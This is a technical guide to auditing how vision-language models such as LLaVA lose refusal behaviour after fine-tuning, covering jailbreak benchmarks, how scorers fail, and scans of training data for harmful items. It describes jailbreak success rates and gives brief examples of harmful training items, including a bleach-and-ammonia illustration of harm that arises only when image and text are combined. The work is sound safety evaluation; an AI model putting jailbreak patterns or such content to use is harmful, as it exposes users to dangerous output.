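| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 6.45% | 78.27% | 26.5% | 91.2% | 36.52% |
| Vicuna-v1.5-13B | 0.38% | 49.81% | 5.5% | 75.2% | 54.54% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 2.12% | 74.23% | 10.0% | 85.2% | 44.72% |
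| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 68.4% | 45.31% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 19.04% | 22.5% | 16.5% | 88.8% | 41.43% |

Each VLLM answered more harmful prompts than its base model on all three tests, but the size of the increase depended heavily on the test. LLaVA-v1.5-7B got worse by 3 points on AdvBench and 17 on XSTest, while MiniGPT-v2 got worse by 19 and 13.5 on the same two tests, so the choice of benchmark can change which model appears to have lost more safety.

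On XSTest, the VLLMs distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as the language models they were built on, but they complied more readily with both. LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered 17.0 points more of the unsafe prompts than Vicuna did and 17.2 points more of the safe ones, so false refusals fell from 26% to 8.8%. The gap between the two answer rates, a simple measure of how well a model separates safe from unsafe requests, was 64.5 points for Vicuna and 64.7 for LLaVA. In the other two pairs, the gap grew by 5.5 and 6.9 points. An auditor who ran only the unsafe prompts might conclude that the model could no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

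A helpfulness check catches two other mistakes. A model that produces nonsense does not refuse, so refusal-phrase matching counts its answers as successful attacks. A model can also look safe because it refuses nearly everything. Chameleon, another model that Peng and colleagues tested, gave safe answers to at least 98.9% of the harmful prompts in every task it could do, but had the lowest usefulness score of all the models on questions about images.

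The LLaVA models did not collapse in this way. On AlpacaEval, which rates free-form answers, LLaVA-v1.5-7B won 61.5% of comparisons with a reference model and Vicuna-7B won 62.5%. LLaVA's MMLU accuracy was 12 points lower than Vicuna's, so fine-tuning had reduced its knowledge as well as its refusals. MiniGPT-v2 lost only 4 points on MMLU although its AdvBench score was much worse, which suggests that safety and knowledge do not decline at the same rate.

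### How precise a score from 200 prompts is

A benchmark is a small sample of the harmful requests a model could receive. LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered 53 of the 200 unsafe XSTest prompts, and with another 200 of the same kind it might have answered 45 or 60. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible underlying rates. For an observed share p of n prompts, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

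[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.265 and n = 200, the interval runs from 20.9% to 33.0%. Vicuna-7B answered 19 prompts, and its interval runs from 6.2% to 14.4%. The intervals do not overlap, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain the difference.

For the 13B pair, the counts are 11 and 20. Vicuna's interval is 3.1% to 9.6% and LLaVA's is 6.6% to 14.9%, so they overlap. Overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equally safe, however, and comparing them wastes information, because both models answered the same prompts. The exact McNemar test uses only the prompts on which the models differ. Let b be the number that only the VLLM answered and c the number that only the base model answered. If fine-tuning made no difference, each of these prompts would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. When b is larger than c, the two-sided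 p-value is

p = 2 × [C(b + c, 0) + C(b + c, 1) + … + C(b + c, c)] / 2^(b + c)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of a real difference.

Zong and colleagues published only totals, which give b − c but not b (the number of prompts only LLaVA answered) or c (the number only Vicuna answered). For the 7B pair, b − c is 34. The p-value would be highest if LLaVA refused all 19 prompts that Vicuna answered. Then b would be 53, c would be 19, and the p-value would still be only about 0.0001. For the 13B pair, b − c is 9, and whether the difference is significant at the 0.05 level depends on the individual answers. If Vicuna alone answered four prompts and LLaVA alone answered 13, the p-value is 0.049. With five and 14, it is 0.064. An auditor should therefore keep the result for each prompt as well as the total.

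AdvBench is larger and gives more precise scores. Zong and colleagues describe it as 500 instructions, but most of their percentages fit a total of 520, the number that *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) uses. MiniGPT-v2's 19.04%, for example, is 99 out of 520. None of Llama-2-Chat's answers counted as a success, so b is 99, c is 0 and the difference is clearly statistically significant. Vicuna-7B's 3.28% is about 17 prompts and LLaVA's 6.45% is about 34. That difference is small, but it is also significant under the McNemar test, no matter how many prompts succeeded against both models.

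These calculations treat the prompts as independent, but benchmark writers tend to produce several on the same theme, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. The calculations also cover only one trained model, so they can show that this copy of LLaVA is less safe than Vicuna, but not whether the training recipe generally has that effect. Testing the recipe requires several training runs with different random seeds.

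### What each kind of scorer gets wrong

A confidence interval doesn't account for answers that the scorer labelled incorrectly. The three common kinds of scorer make different mistakes, some of which can create a false difference between the two models or hide a real one.

Matching answers against a list of refusal phrases takes very little compute and always gives the same result for the same answers. But it can't distinguish harmful instructions from a harmless reply, a joke or a refusal in words that are not on the list. Fine-tuning may change how a model phrases its refusals. The error would then be larger for the VLLM than for the base model, and part of the measured loss of safety would come from the matching method.

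A guard classifier scores an answer by its content, but it uses its own list of risks. In the supplement to *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA-v1.5-7B on MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests with images. The attack success rate (ASR) was 96.37% when measured by matching refusal phrases and 33.92% when measured by Llama Guard 3. The classifier worked on illegal activity, hate speech and privacy but failed on government decisions, financial advice and health consultation. Wang and colleagues prefer the phrase list because every request in the benchmark is meant to be harmful, though they accept that it may exaggerate the ASR. Their argument depends on the benchmark's definition of harm. An auditor who sees nothing wrong with ordinary advice about savings would consider many of the extra answers counted by phrase matching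 harmless.

The third option is a model judge, a general-purpose language model that reads the request and the answer and applies written criteria. Its verdicts can depend on how those criteria are worded. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and wrote 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The judge scored answers from six models to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard text benchmark. For DeepSeek V3, the share of answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the versions. Rephrasing the instructions, while keeping the same structure and the same kind of role for the judge, could move the score by 20.1 points.

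In Zhang's experiment, the safest and least safe models hardly changed rank, while models in the middle often swapped places. Results varied most on requests for copyrighted text, by up to 39.6 points, and didn't vary on harassment requests. The experiment had no human labels, so it can't show which wording of the judge's instructions was most accurate. Researchers running a paired test should use the same judge and instructions for both models and publish the exact instructions.

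Model judges err in different directions. When Zong and colleagues checked 100 of GPT-4's safety labels by hand, the reviewer disagreed with 11 of the 50 "safe" labels and 8 of the 50 "unsafe" ones. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that accept audio, people checked 500 answers and found that the judge had wrongly flagged 43 as unsafe and missed three unsafe ones. In all 43, the model had refused and then added harmless related material, such as advice on prevention. Such a judge could therefore make a VLLM that gives longer refusals than its base model appear less safe.

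Wan and colleagues compared eight scorers on the same answers. They used an automated jailbreak on two text-only models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and collected 1,040 answers to AdvBench prompts. One of the researchers labelled every answer by hand and found 48 successful attacks. The table gives the errors of four of the scorers against those labels, and the attack success rate (ASR) calculated from each scorer's errors.

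| Scorer | Successes missed | Other answers counted as successes | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | 4.6% |
| Refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation, a content filter, came close to the human total but was right about only 13 of the 58 answers it flagged. Its misses and false alarms nearly canceled out, so agreement on the overall ASR doesn't show that a scorer works. Many of the false alarms were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons, because the filter scores the answer without the request. GPT-4o matched the human labels best when used as a judge with explicit criteria and a yes-or-no verdict. Its Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement.

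Llama Guard 3 missed few attacks on AdvBench but many on MM-SafetyBench, probably because AdvBench mostly covers crimes and abuse, which Llama Guard 3 can detect. Auditors need to check a scorer on each new benchmark before relying on it, even if it worked well on another.

The choice of scorer can reverse a comparison. Llama-2 was more vulnerable than Llama-3 according to the HarmBench classifier (4.4% vs. 1.9%) but less vulnerable according to OpenAI Moderation (3.5% vs. 7.7%). Human labels showed almost no difference between them. When a judge scores responses from 1 to 5, the cutoff also matters. Counting scores of 3 or more as successful attacks gave an ASR of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

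Zong and colleagues scored their answers a second time with Llama Guard, which makes it possible to see which of their differences survive.

| Pair | Test | Refusal phrases: base → VLLM | Llama Guard: base → VLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LLaVA-7B | XSTest unsafe | 9.5% → 26.5% | 1.5% → 11.0% |
| Vicuna-7B, LLaVA-7B | AdvBench under pressure | 69.42% → 78.27% | 80.96% → 81.15% |
| Vicuna-13B, LLaVA-13B | XSTest unsafe | 5.5% → 10.0% | 1.0% → 1.0% |
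| Vicuna-13B, LLaVA-13B | AdvBench under pressure | 49.81% → 74.23% | 65.38% → 82.14% |
| Llama-2-Chat, MiniGPT-v2 | AdvBench | 0% → 19.04% | 2.12% → 12.5% |

Both scorers show a loss of safety in LLaVA-v1.5-7B on XSTest and in MiniGPT-v2. For LLaVA-v1.5-13B, the loss on plain requests depends on the scorer, since Llama Guard also flagged only one more harmful answer than for Vicuna on plain AdvBench (0.38% compared with 0.19%). Both scorers show a large loss on the jailbreak test, which pressures the model to agree, so the evidence that fine-tuning weakened this model comes mainly from that test. Comparisons of cleaned models with the originals need the same caution, since some scores differ by only a few points.

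Llama Guard labelled about 11 of Llama-2-Chat's answers to AdvBench unsafe, although every answer contained a refusal phrase. Llama Guard may have mislabelled refusals as harmful, or Llama-2-Chat may have refused and then helped anyway. Reading those answers would show which happened. The answers on which two scorers disagree are the best ones to check by hand. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, all eight scorers agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, leaving only 112 to check.

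### Adding images to the test

Text-only tests may understate the harm that fine-tuning does, so the next step is to test the VLLM with images. A text-only base model can't process images, which makes it harder to tell whether the results show a loss of safety.

*Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues, 2024) compared three VLLMs with language models from the same families: LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna 13B, Qwen-VL-Chat with Qwen-Chat 7B, and InternLM-XComposer2 with InternLM2-Chat 7B. The researchers chose 40 questions, five from each of eight prohibited areas, including illegal activity, violations of privacy, political campaigning and unqualified professional advice. They asked each question plainly and with each of four jailbreak texts that had worked on ChatGPT, which made 40 plain and 160 jailbreak prompts.

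The language models received text alone. Each VLLM received every prompt twice, once with a related picture and once with a plain white image. The related picture was the one in LLaVA's pretraining data that CLIP rated closest to the question. The researchers labelled all 1,800 answers themselves as refusals, neutral, harmful or not applicable. For example, an answer was neutral if the question asked how to screen job applicants by race and the model explained how to prevent discrimination. Matching refusal phrases would have counted this answer as a successful attack. On a sample of 100 answers, the labellers' agreement was 0.674 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. People therefore often disagreed about what counted as harmful.

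LLaVA gave harmful answers more often than Vicuna, by 27.5 percentage points with the jailbreaks and 6 points without them. The other two VLLMs also gave more harmful answers than their paired language models, but fewer than LLaVA.

The 6-point difference is weak evidence because it amounts to only two or three of the 40 questions. Even if no question changed in the other direction, six questions, or 15 points, would be needed for a significant result on the McNemar test. The 27.5-point difference, about 44 of the 160 jailbreak prompts, is much more convincing. However, these prompts are four versions of the same 40 questions, so they aren't independent, and a confidence interval should be computed by resampling questions with all four versions kept together.

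The design also changes both the weights and the input. Pantazopoulos and colleagues used a white image to stand in for a text-only prompt, but it still adds image vectors to the input. A difference between Vicuna with text and LLaVA with a white image could therefore come from the changed weights, the extra vectors or both. The choice of image did affect the results, since a related picture led to more harmful answers than a white one on plain questions but fewer with jailbreaks. Removing the image, as Zong and colleagues did, isolates the effect of the changed weights.

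There is also some doubt about the Qwen pair, because Zong and colleagues list the language model inside Qwen-VL-Chat as QwenLM-7B, without the "Chat" they include in the name of MiniGPT-v2's base model. If Qwen-VL-Chat was built on the pretrained Qwen, part of the difference may reflect safety training that Qwen-VL-Chat never had.

Zong and colleagues used two image tests. FigStep puts 500 harmful questions into pictures as written text, to test whether a model still refuses when it has to read the request from an image. LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered 90.4% of them. VLGuard, which they built, has 1,000 test images. LLaVA answered 87.5% of the harmful instructions about harmless images and 72.6% of the instructions about harmful ones. It isn't clear how much of this is due to lost safety, because Vicuna was never trained to refuse requests in pictures.

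An auditor can add a control to FigStep by giving the same questions as typed text to both the base language model and the VLLM. The difference between the two models' scores on typed questions measures the loss of text refusals. The difference between the VLLM's typed and pictured scores measures what the image adds. This control can't be used for VLGuard's harmful images, where the danger may lie in the picture itself. VLGuard also applies a strict standard. In one example, it classifies an image as sexually explicit, and MiniGPT-v2 fails by describing a woman in a brown dress and sunglasses by a window.

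How often a model refuses also depends on the form of the answer. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests that differed only in whether the model should reply in words or mark a place in the image. Averaged over five models, the refusal rate was 31 to 59 percentage points lower for marking than for replying in words, depending on the subject. LLaVA's instruction data has many items that ask for the coordinates of an image region, so an audit of LLaVA that scores only written answers could miss a common kind of compliance.

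### Which tests and judges researchers use in 2026

The older benchmarks remain in use. Wan and colleagues and Peng and colleagues used AdvBench in 2026, and *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) tests with FigStep. Newer benchmarks cover situations the older ones miss. *SafeRI* (2026), a study of safety controls for VLLMs, reports results on SPA-VL, HADES and MSSBench. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery* (2026) uses JailBreakV and images with small computed changes, and *EviSafe* (2026) cites DUAL-Bench, a test of excessive refusal.

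| What the auditor wants to measure | Tests in current use |
|---|---|
| Refusal of typed harmful requests | AdvBench, HarmBench, XSTest unsafe prompts |
| Refusal of harmful requests written inside an image | FigStep |
| Safe answers to harmful questions about images | SPA-VL, VLGuard |
| Resistance to jailbreaks that use text or images | JailBreakV, HADES |
| Noticing when a picture makes a request dangerous | MSSBench |
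| False refusals | XSTest safe prompts, DUAL-Bench |
| Helpfulness | MMLU for text; MMBench and MM-Vet for images |

MSSBench is particularly useful because half of its 1,960 pairs of requests and images are safe. A model can't score well on it by refusing everything, and a general shift towards compliance shows up in both halves. To compare results with those of Zong and colleagues, an auditor still needs AdvBench and XSTest. Old public prompts may be in the training data of newer models, as Pantazopoulos and colleagues warn about jailbreaks, so an auditor should confirm a low attack success rate on them with unpublished prompts.

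Classifiers and model judges have largely replaced lists of refusal phrases. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers found in a June 2025 search. Of these, 39 used classifiers, 35 used model judges, 14 used refusal phrases and 13 used human labels, and some papers combined these methods. Llama Guard was the most common classifier. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave no definition.

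Peng and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, to judge whether each answer was harmful in itself and whether it was harmful as a reply to the request. When they replaced it with a much larger model from the same family, the share of text answers labelled unsafe as replies rose only from 21.7% to 22.2%. For questions where both the text and the image were harmful, the share rose from 31.4% to 42.0%. The choice of judge seems to affect results more on image tests, so an auditor should do more of the hand-checking on those tests.

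## Searching the instruction data for harmful examples

When the paired tests show that a VLLM refuses less than its base model, the next step is to look for harmful examples in the instruction data. The auditor splits the data by source, runs a guard classifier on the questions and answers, and runs an image classifier on the pictures. The auditor then reviews the flagged examples by hand, along with a random sample of the rest. Zong and colleagues report only what a guard classifier flagged, so some of their 247 items may be harmless.

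### What Llama Guard found in LLaVA's data

Zong and colleagues think the true number of harmful examples is probably higher than 247, because Llama Guard misses some harmful text. In one of their tests, LLaVA-v1.5-13B wrote a fake product review meant to manipulate sales, and Llama Guard labelled it safe. The review praises a smartphone's camera and battery, so it looks harmless without the request that prompted it.

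Their appendix shows five of the flagged items, three of which are text-only chats. In the first, the assistant plays a part in an erotic story. In the second, it writes an article against celebrating Christmas, then makes it more hostile and mocks a politician at the user's request. The third is a song in Serbian about drugs.

The other two items have images. In one, the instruction is to give the coordinates of the image region that matches a crude sexual phrase, and the answer is four numbers. In the other, the first question is where a guitar is, and the second is whether a person in the photo is naked, which is answered "Yes".

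"Harmful image-text data" therefore only partly describes what they found. Five examples chosen for an appendix can't show how many of the 247 flagged items include an image, but anyone who repeats the scan can count them. In the two image examples, the offensive material is in the question or the picture, while the training loss covers only the answer, which is a set of coordinates or the single word "Yes". These items give the model little practice in starting a long answer to a harmful request, and the chats give it much more.

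A reviewer might also reject some of the flags. For example, the singer in the Serbian song calls drugs the road to ruin and ends by urging the listener to fight them. None of the five items gives instructions for a crime, which is what many AdvBench prompts ask for. If the other flagged items are similar, they could raise the AdvBench score only by making the model less likely to refuse requests on subjects the items don't cover.

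### Splitting the data and scanning the text

Splitting the data first shows where the flags are concentrated. If 200 of the 247 flagged items came from ShareGPT, they would make up 0.5% of that source, over ten times the overall rate of 0.04%. The auditor should record each item's source, whether it has an image, and the length of its answers.

The image folder doesn't always identify which question set an example came from. *Safe-LLaVA* (Kim, Sirnam and colleagues, 2025) lists five image collections behind the instruction data, and several of the ten question sets use photographs from one of them, COCO. The wording of the question usually identifies the set. For example, a request for "the bounding box coordinate" can only come from the sets about image regions.

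The auditor then runs the guard classifier once for every answer, with the question and the earlier conversation as context. One label for a whole item is less useful because its answers can differ. In the Christmas chat, for example, the first answer is mild and the later ones are abusive. The question is included because the classifier cannot recognise something like the fake review without it.

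A separate label for the question helps to sort the results:

| Question | Answer | What the item probably is | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Compliance with a harmful request | Review first |
| Safe | Unsafe | Unrequested harmful content, or a false alarm | Review |
| Unsafe | Safe | A refusal or a careful reply, but sometimes a missed harmful answer | Keep, after checking a sample |
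| Safe | Safe | An ordinary item | Include in the random sample |

An auditor who saves the classifier's probability for the "unsafe" label, along with the label, can change the threshold later without repeating the scan. This probability is the classifier's estimate that an answer is unsafe, so ranking examples by their effect on the fine-tuned model requires a different method.

Zong and colleagues used a 2023 guard that accepts only text, so their scan could not find items where the picture was the problem. Newer guards accept images. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes Llama Guard 4 as a classifier that Meta made by cutting down a larger multimodal model, Llama 4 Scout. The classifier handles text in English and other languages, with or without images. According to *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026), it checks the question and picture together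 against a list of hazards from the industry group MLCommons. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate video with sound, tests most of the other recent guards in this table.

| Guard | Input | Where it fits in a scan |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | Text | Repeating the original scan |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | Text | ShareGPT conversations |
| Llama Guard 4 | Text, or text with images | Items with images |
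| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, SingGuard-4B, Shieldstral-1.0-3B | Text and images | Items with images |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-3B | Text, images, video and audio | Separate labels for question and answer |
| LlavaGuard | Images | Pictures on their own |

Developers build most guards to screen live conversations, and some guards classify only the user's request. An auditor needs to know whether the answer is harmful, so it is worth checking what a guard's label refers to before running the guard on 665,000 items.

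### How many of the flags are right

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful examples are rare. Let π be the share of items that are truly harmful, r the recall (the share of harmful items that the classifier flags) and f the false-positive rate (the share of harmless items that it flags). The share of flags that are right, called precision, is

precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

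Suppose 0.1% of LLaVA's 665,000 items are harmful, and the classifier has a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It would flag about 332 of the 665 harmful items and about 664 of the 664,335 harmless ones. Only about a third of the flagged items would be harmful, despite the low false-positive rate.

Llama Guard must have had a lower false-positive rate than this on LLaVA's data. It flagged 247 items in total, so even if every flag were wrong, the rate would be only 0.037%. Without a hand review, however, the total number of harmful examples could be well below or well above 247. The best estimate is 247 × precision / recall, which gives these values:

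| Share of the 247 flags that are right | Recall 80% | Recall 50% | Recall 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 309 | 494 | 1,235 |
| Half | 154 | 247 | 618 |
| One third | 103 | 165 | 412 |

The highest estimate is 12 times the lowest, which matters for any argument about dose. By the rough measure used earlier, 1,235 items would equal 9.6 fully harmful batches instead of 1.9. Recall also varies with the material, as Llama Guard 3's uneven results on AdvBench and MM-SafetyBench showed.

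An audit of the same data for a different problem shows how much the base rate matters. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o to search LLaVA's training data for mentions of age, gender, race, eye colour and body weight, which they treat as breaches of privacy. The supplement to *Safe-LLaVA* compares GPT-4o's labels with a person's on 500 random items. The person found such mentions in 146 items, and GPT-4o flagged 141 of these. It also flagged 28 of the other 354.

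GPT-4o therefore had a recall of 97%, a false-positive rate of 7.9% and a precision of 83%. The precision was high because 29% of the items contained biometric mentions. If only 0.1% of items were harmful, and recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, about one in 80 flagged items would be harmful. The supplement gives a false-positive figure of 5.6%, which divides the 28 false positives by all 500 items. The false-positive rate used to calculate precision should instead divide them by the 354 items without biometric mentions.

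### How the definition of harm changes the count

Kim and colleagues flagged far more of the instruction data than Llama Guard did. They counted about 200,000 mentions of gender in the answers, 26,300 of age, 5,500 of race, 1,800 of body weight and 150 of eye colour. Most were ordinary descriptions, such as a man reading a book. These are not harmful examples by the definition used here, but a developer worried about face recognition or privacy law might still want to remove them.

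Their cleaning method also shows why a "safe" version of a dataset can be unsuitable for testing the effect of harmful data. GPT-4o replaced the answers to direct questions about these traits with a fixed refusal. When other answers mentioned a trait, it substituted a neutral word, so "a young Asian man" became "a person". It left everything else unchanged. If a model trained on this data refuses more harmful requests, the added refusals could be the reason. The privacy cleaning also did not target the kinds of content Llama Guard flagged.

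Two papers describe the released Safe-LLaVA files differently. Kim and colleagues describe a full cleaned dataset, with unaffected items left unchanged. *PrivMark* (2026), which uses the dataset to study privacy leaks, describes a release with only the items that mention a biometric trait, each with a neutral version and a refusal. It took 4,397 pairs of descriptions and 4,526 pairs with refusals from the release. Counting the items before training on Safe-LLaVA would help show whether the release is the full dataset.

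### Scanning the images

Some pictures are harmful whatever question comes with them, and a text guard can't find them. In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned VLLMs on labelled images to detect such pictures. The resulting classifier takes a picture and a written policy with nine categories, including violence, nudity, weapons and self-harm, and returns a rating, a category and a short explanation. An auditor can edit the policy, for example to allow pictures of legally owned guns.

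On a test set of 824 samples, Helff and colleagues compared it with other models:

| Model | Unsafe images found (recall) | Flags that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard-7B | 91.4% | 88.0% |
| LlavaGuard-0.5B | 86.7% | 87.9% |
| ImageGuard | 83.3% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4o | 56.0% | 81.1% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 45.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.6% | 100% |

LlavaGuard had an advantage in this test because its training examples came from the same collection and followed the same policy. Llama Guard 3 Vision did so badly partly because Meta designed it to screen conversations, not pictures alone. *SingGuard* (2026) also found this weakness when it tested guards on images without text, scoring them by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 0.0025 on weapons, and Llama Guard 4 scored well below 0.7 on most of the test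 sets. An auditor who runs either model on LLaVA's pictures alone could miss harmful images and wrongly conclude that the data is clean.

The precision figures in the table don't carry over to ordinary photographs, because a much larger share of the test set is unsafe than in a normal dataset. The false-positive rate doesn't carry over either. The published accuracy and recall imply that LlavaGuard-7B wrongly flagged about 10% of the safe test images. In an earlier workshop paper, Helff and colleagues reported about 20% for a 13-billion-parameter version. At 10%, LlavaGuard would flag about 130,000 of the 1.3 million pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, even if all of them were safe. When Helff and colleagues ran LlavaGuard on ImageNet, it flagged only 20,000. The test set evidently has many more borderline pictures than ImageNet.

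Two classifiers can flag similar numbers of images and still disagree about which images are unsafe. For example, the general-purpose model that LlavaGuard was built on flagged 23,000 ImageNet images, but these included only 22% of the images that LlavaGuard flagged.

The scan itself takes fairly little compute. The smallest LlavaGuard model takes 0.075 seconds per image on an A100 GPU, so it could check the roughly 625,000 LLaVA items with pictures in about 13 hours. Assuming one picture per sample, the 22 million samples of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 would take about 19 days on one GPU.

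### The toxicity audit of LLaVA's pretraining data

In *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets*, Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues (2025) ran LlavaGuard-7B on the 558,000 image-caption pairs from LLaVA's first training stage. It flagged 7,600 images. They gave LlavaGuard's ratings and explanations to a language model, Command R+, which confirmed 7,111 of them. A separate text classifier, Toxic-BERT, flagged 892 captions with more than 80% confidence. The two lists shared 472 pairs, so they removed 7,531 pairs in total, or 1.3% of the data.

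Command R+ received LlavaGuard's written output but not the images. If LlavaGuard mistook a kitchen knife for a weapon in a fight, Command R+ could not check the picture, so its agreement is weak confirmation. Kanjula and colleagues report no human check of the removed pairs and leave this to future work. They also did not retrain LLaVA on the cleaned data, so their audit can't show whether removing the pairs made the model safer.

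Their 7,531 pairs should not be added to Zong and colleagues' 247 items, because the two audits covered different datasets and different kinds of content. An unsafe picture with a neutral caption doesn't count as a harmful example here. Toxic pretraining pairs also can't be the reason LLaVA-v1.5 refuses fewer typed requests, because the first training stage changes only the projection layer. They might still affect how the model responds to pictures.

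LlavaGuard flagged 1.4% of LLaVA's pretraining images, 1.5% of ImageNet, and 1.2% of 7.94 million images in *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of text-to-image models. These rates are surprisingly close for such different collections. Unsafe images may be about equally common in all three, or LlavaGuard may wrongly flag around 1% of any large set of photographs. Reviewing a few hundred flagged images from each collection by hand would show which explanation is right.

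### Combining several classifiers

*No Safe Dose* also reports results for three other guards on the same 7.94 million images. ShieldGemma flagged 1.7%, the Stable Diffusion safety checker 2.4% and Llama Guard 3 12.8%. The last figure is hard to reconcile with Helff and colleagues' test, where Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged almost nothing. The difference may come from how each team prompted the model, which is another reason to test a guard on a small labelled sample before a full scan.

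An auditor with several guards has to decide how many of them must agree. *MONET* (2026), an open dataset for text-to-image models, removes an image if any of three detectors flags it. This removed 1.19 million images, in addition to 1.29 million that an earlier safety revision of one source had excluded. About 118.6 million remained. *SafeVision* (2025), which builds a training set of harmful pictures, keeps a picture only if four vision-language models agree about it. Each rule suits its purpose, because a missed image could harm a model trained on MONET, while a harmless picture labelled as harmful would spoil SafeVision's training examples.

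Suppose two guards each have the error rates from the earlier example and make mistakes independently. Flagging an item when either guard flags it raises recall from 50% to 75% but lowers precision from 33% to 27%. Requiring both to flag it raises precision to more than 99% but lowers recall to 25%. Real guards tend to make the same mistakes, so both the gains and the losses will be smaller.

For a diagnosis, it usually makes sense to collect every item that any guard flags and then review those items by hand. Without the review, one oversensitive guard can account for most of the flags. In *No Safe Dose*, removing everything any of the four guards flagged would discard 1.25 million images, or 16% of the data, mostly because of Llama Guard 3. Retraining on so much less data could change the model for reasons unrelated to harm.

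The same study gives some idea of the effect of missed images. The researchers trained image generators on data with different shares of unsafe pictures and measured how often the models produced unsafe images. At the end of the main training runs, the rate was 15.6% with no unsafe pictures in the data, 18.4% when they made up 0.6% of it and about 20% when they made up 1.2%. Filtering therefore reduced unsafe results but didn't eliminate them, and a filter that missed half of the unsafe pictures lost more than half of the benefit of removing them all. These models generate images and do not refuse requests, so the figures can't be applied directly to LLaVA.

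### Harm that appears only when image and text are combined

A picture and a conversation can each be harmless alone but dangerous together. For example, a photograph might show a bottle of bleach beside a bottle of ammonia, while the user asks how much of each to put in the bucket and the answer is half a cup. The conversation contains nothing for a text guard to flag, and an image classifier would detect only two cleaning products. Following the advice would produce poisonous gas.

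Scanning text and images separately can't find examples that are harmful only in combination. The dataset in *ShieldCLIP* (2026), for instance, has text labels from a language model and image labels from two classifiers, one for nudity and one for inappropriate content in general. Separate labels work well for sorting unsafe captions from unsafe pictures, but to find harmful combinations, an auditor needs a guard model that takes the image, question and answer together.

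*Compositional Unalignment* (2026) indicates that few everyday photographs can make a harmless question harmful. For each of 122,218 COCO images, the researchers asked a model to write a question that would be harmless alone but harmful with the picture. The model declined for 93.2% of the images and produced 8,211 examples. The researchers then checked whether each question was harmless alone, matched the picture and was harmful in combination with it. Only 710 images passed, or 0.58% of the original set, and three quarters of these involved dangerous behaviour.

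This figure comes from a model that was used to write harmful combinations deliberately. People and programs that write questions about photographs normally don't do this, so the number that occur by accident in LLaVA's data is likely to be much lower. Some could still occur, because many of LLaVA's pictures come from COCO.

These cases are also hard to recognise. Of the 4,059 examples that passed the first two checks, 83% failed the third because the combination was harmless. A guard set to look for harmful combinations would probably raise many false alarms too. An auditor can reduce the work by scoring each item's text alone, its image alone and everything together, then reading the items where only the combined score is high.

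Current guard models are still weak at interpreting images and text together. In the *SingGuard* tests, hateful memes were the hardest category for every model, and none reached an F1 above 0.87. In a hateful meme, the face or place in the image can turn an innocent sentence into an insult.

### Reviewing the flagged examples by hand

At a minute each, reading 247 items takes about four hours, and the roughly 1,000 flags in the worked example would take about 17, which is still manageable. The reviewer should see the picture, the whole conversation and the answer, because the model is trained on all of them. The reviewer should mainly judge whether the answer is harmful, so a crude question followed by a refusal should stay in the data.

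Two people should review each flagged example independently, because reviewers differ. *TSHA* (2026), a benchmark of safety hazards in images and video, reports that two auditors checked the labels in a 10% sample. The researchers divided the sample by source and question type so that small sources were represented. One auditor found wrong labels in 1.1% of the sample and the other in 4.3%, although they agreed exactly on 95% of the items. If harmful examples make up about 0.1% of the data, a difference of three percentage points between reviewers is far larger than the share they are trying to measure.

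Mixing unflagged items into the review helps reveal such differences. A reviewer who knows that a classifier has flagged every item may start to agree with it out of habit. In a study by Helff and colleagues, people agreed with 88% of LlavaGuard's ratings, but they could see each rating before they answered. Hiding the classifier's label gives a fairer test. The auditor should also find reviewers for each language among the flagged items, since machine translation could easily miss the tone of something like the Serbian song.

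### Sampling the items that no classifier flagged

Reviewing the flagged items by hand measures the scan's precision, but estimating how much the scan missed requires a random sample of the unflagged items. If a share p of the unflagged items is harmful, the chance that a sample of n contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a sample contains no harmful items, setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the harmful share. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

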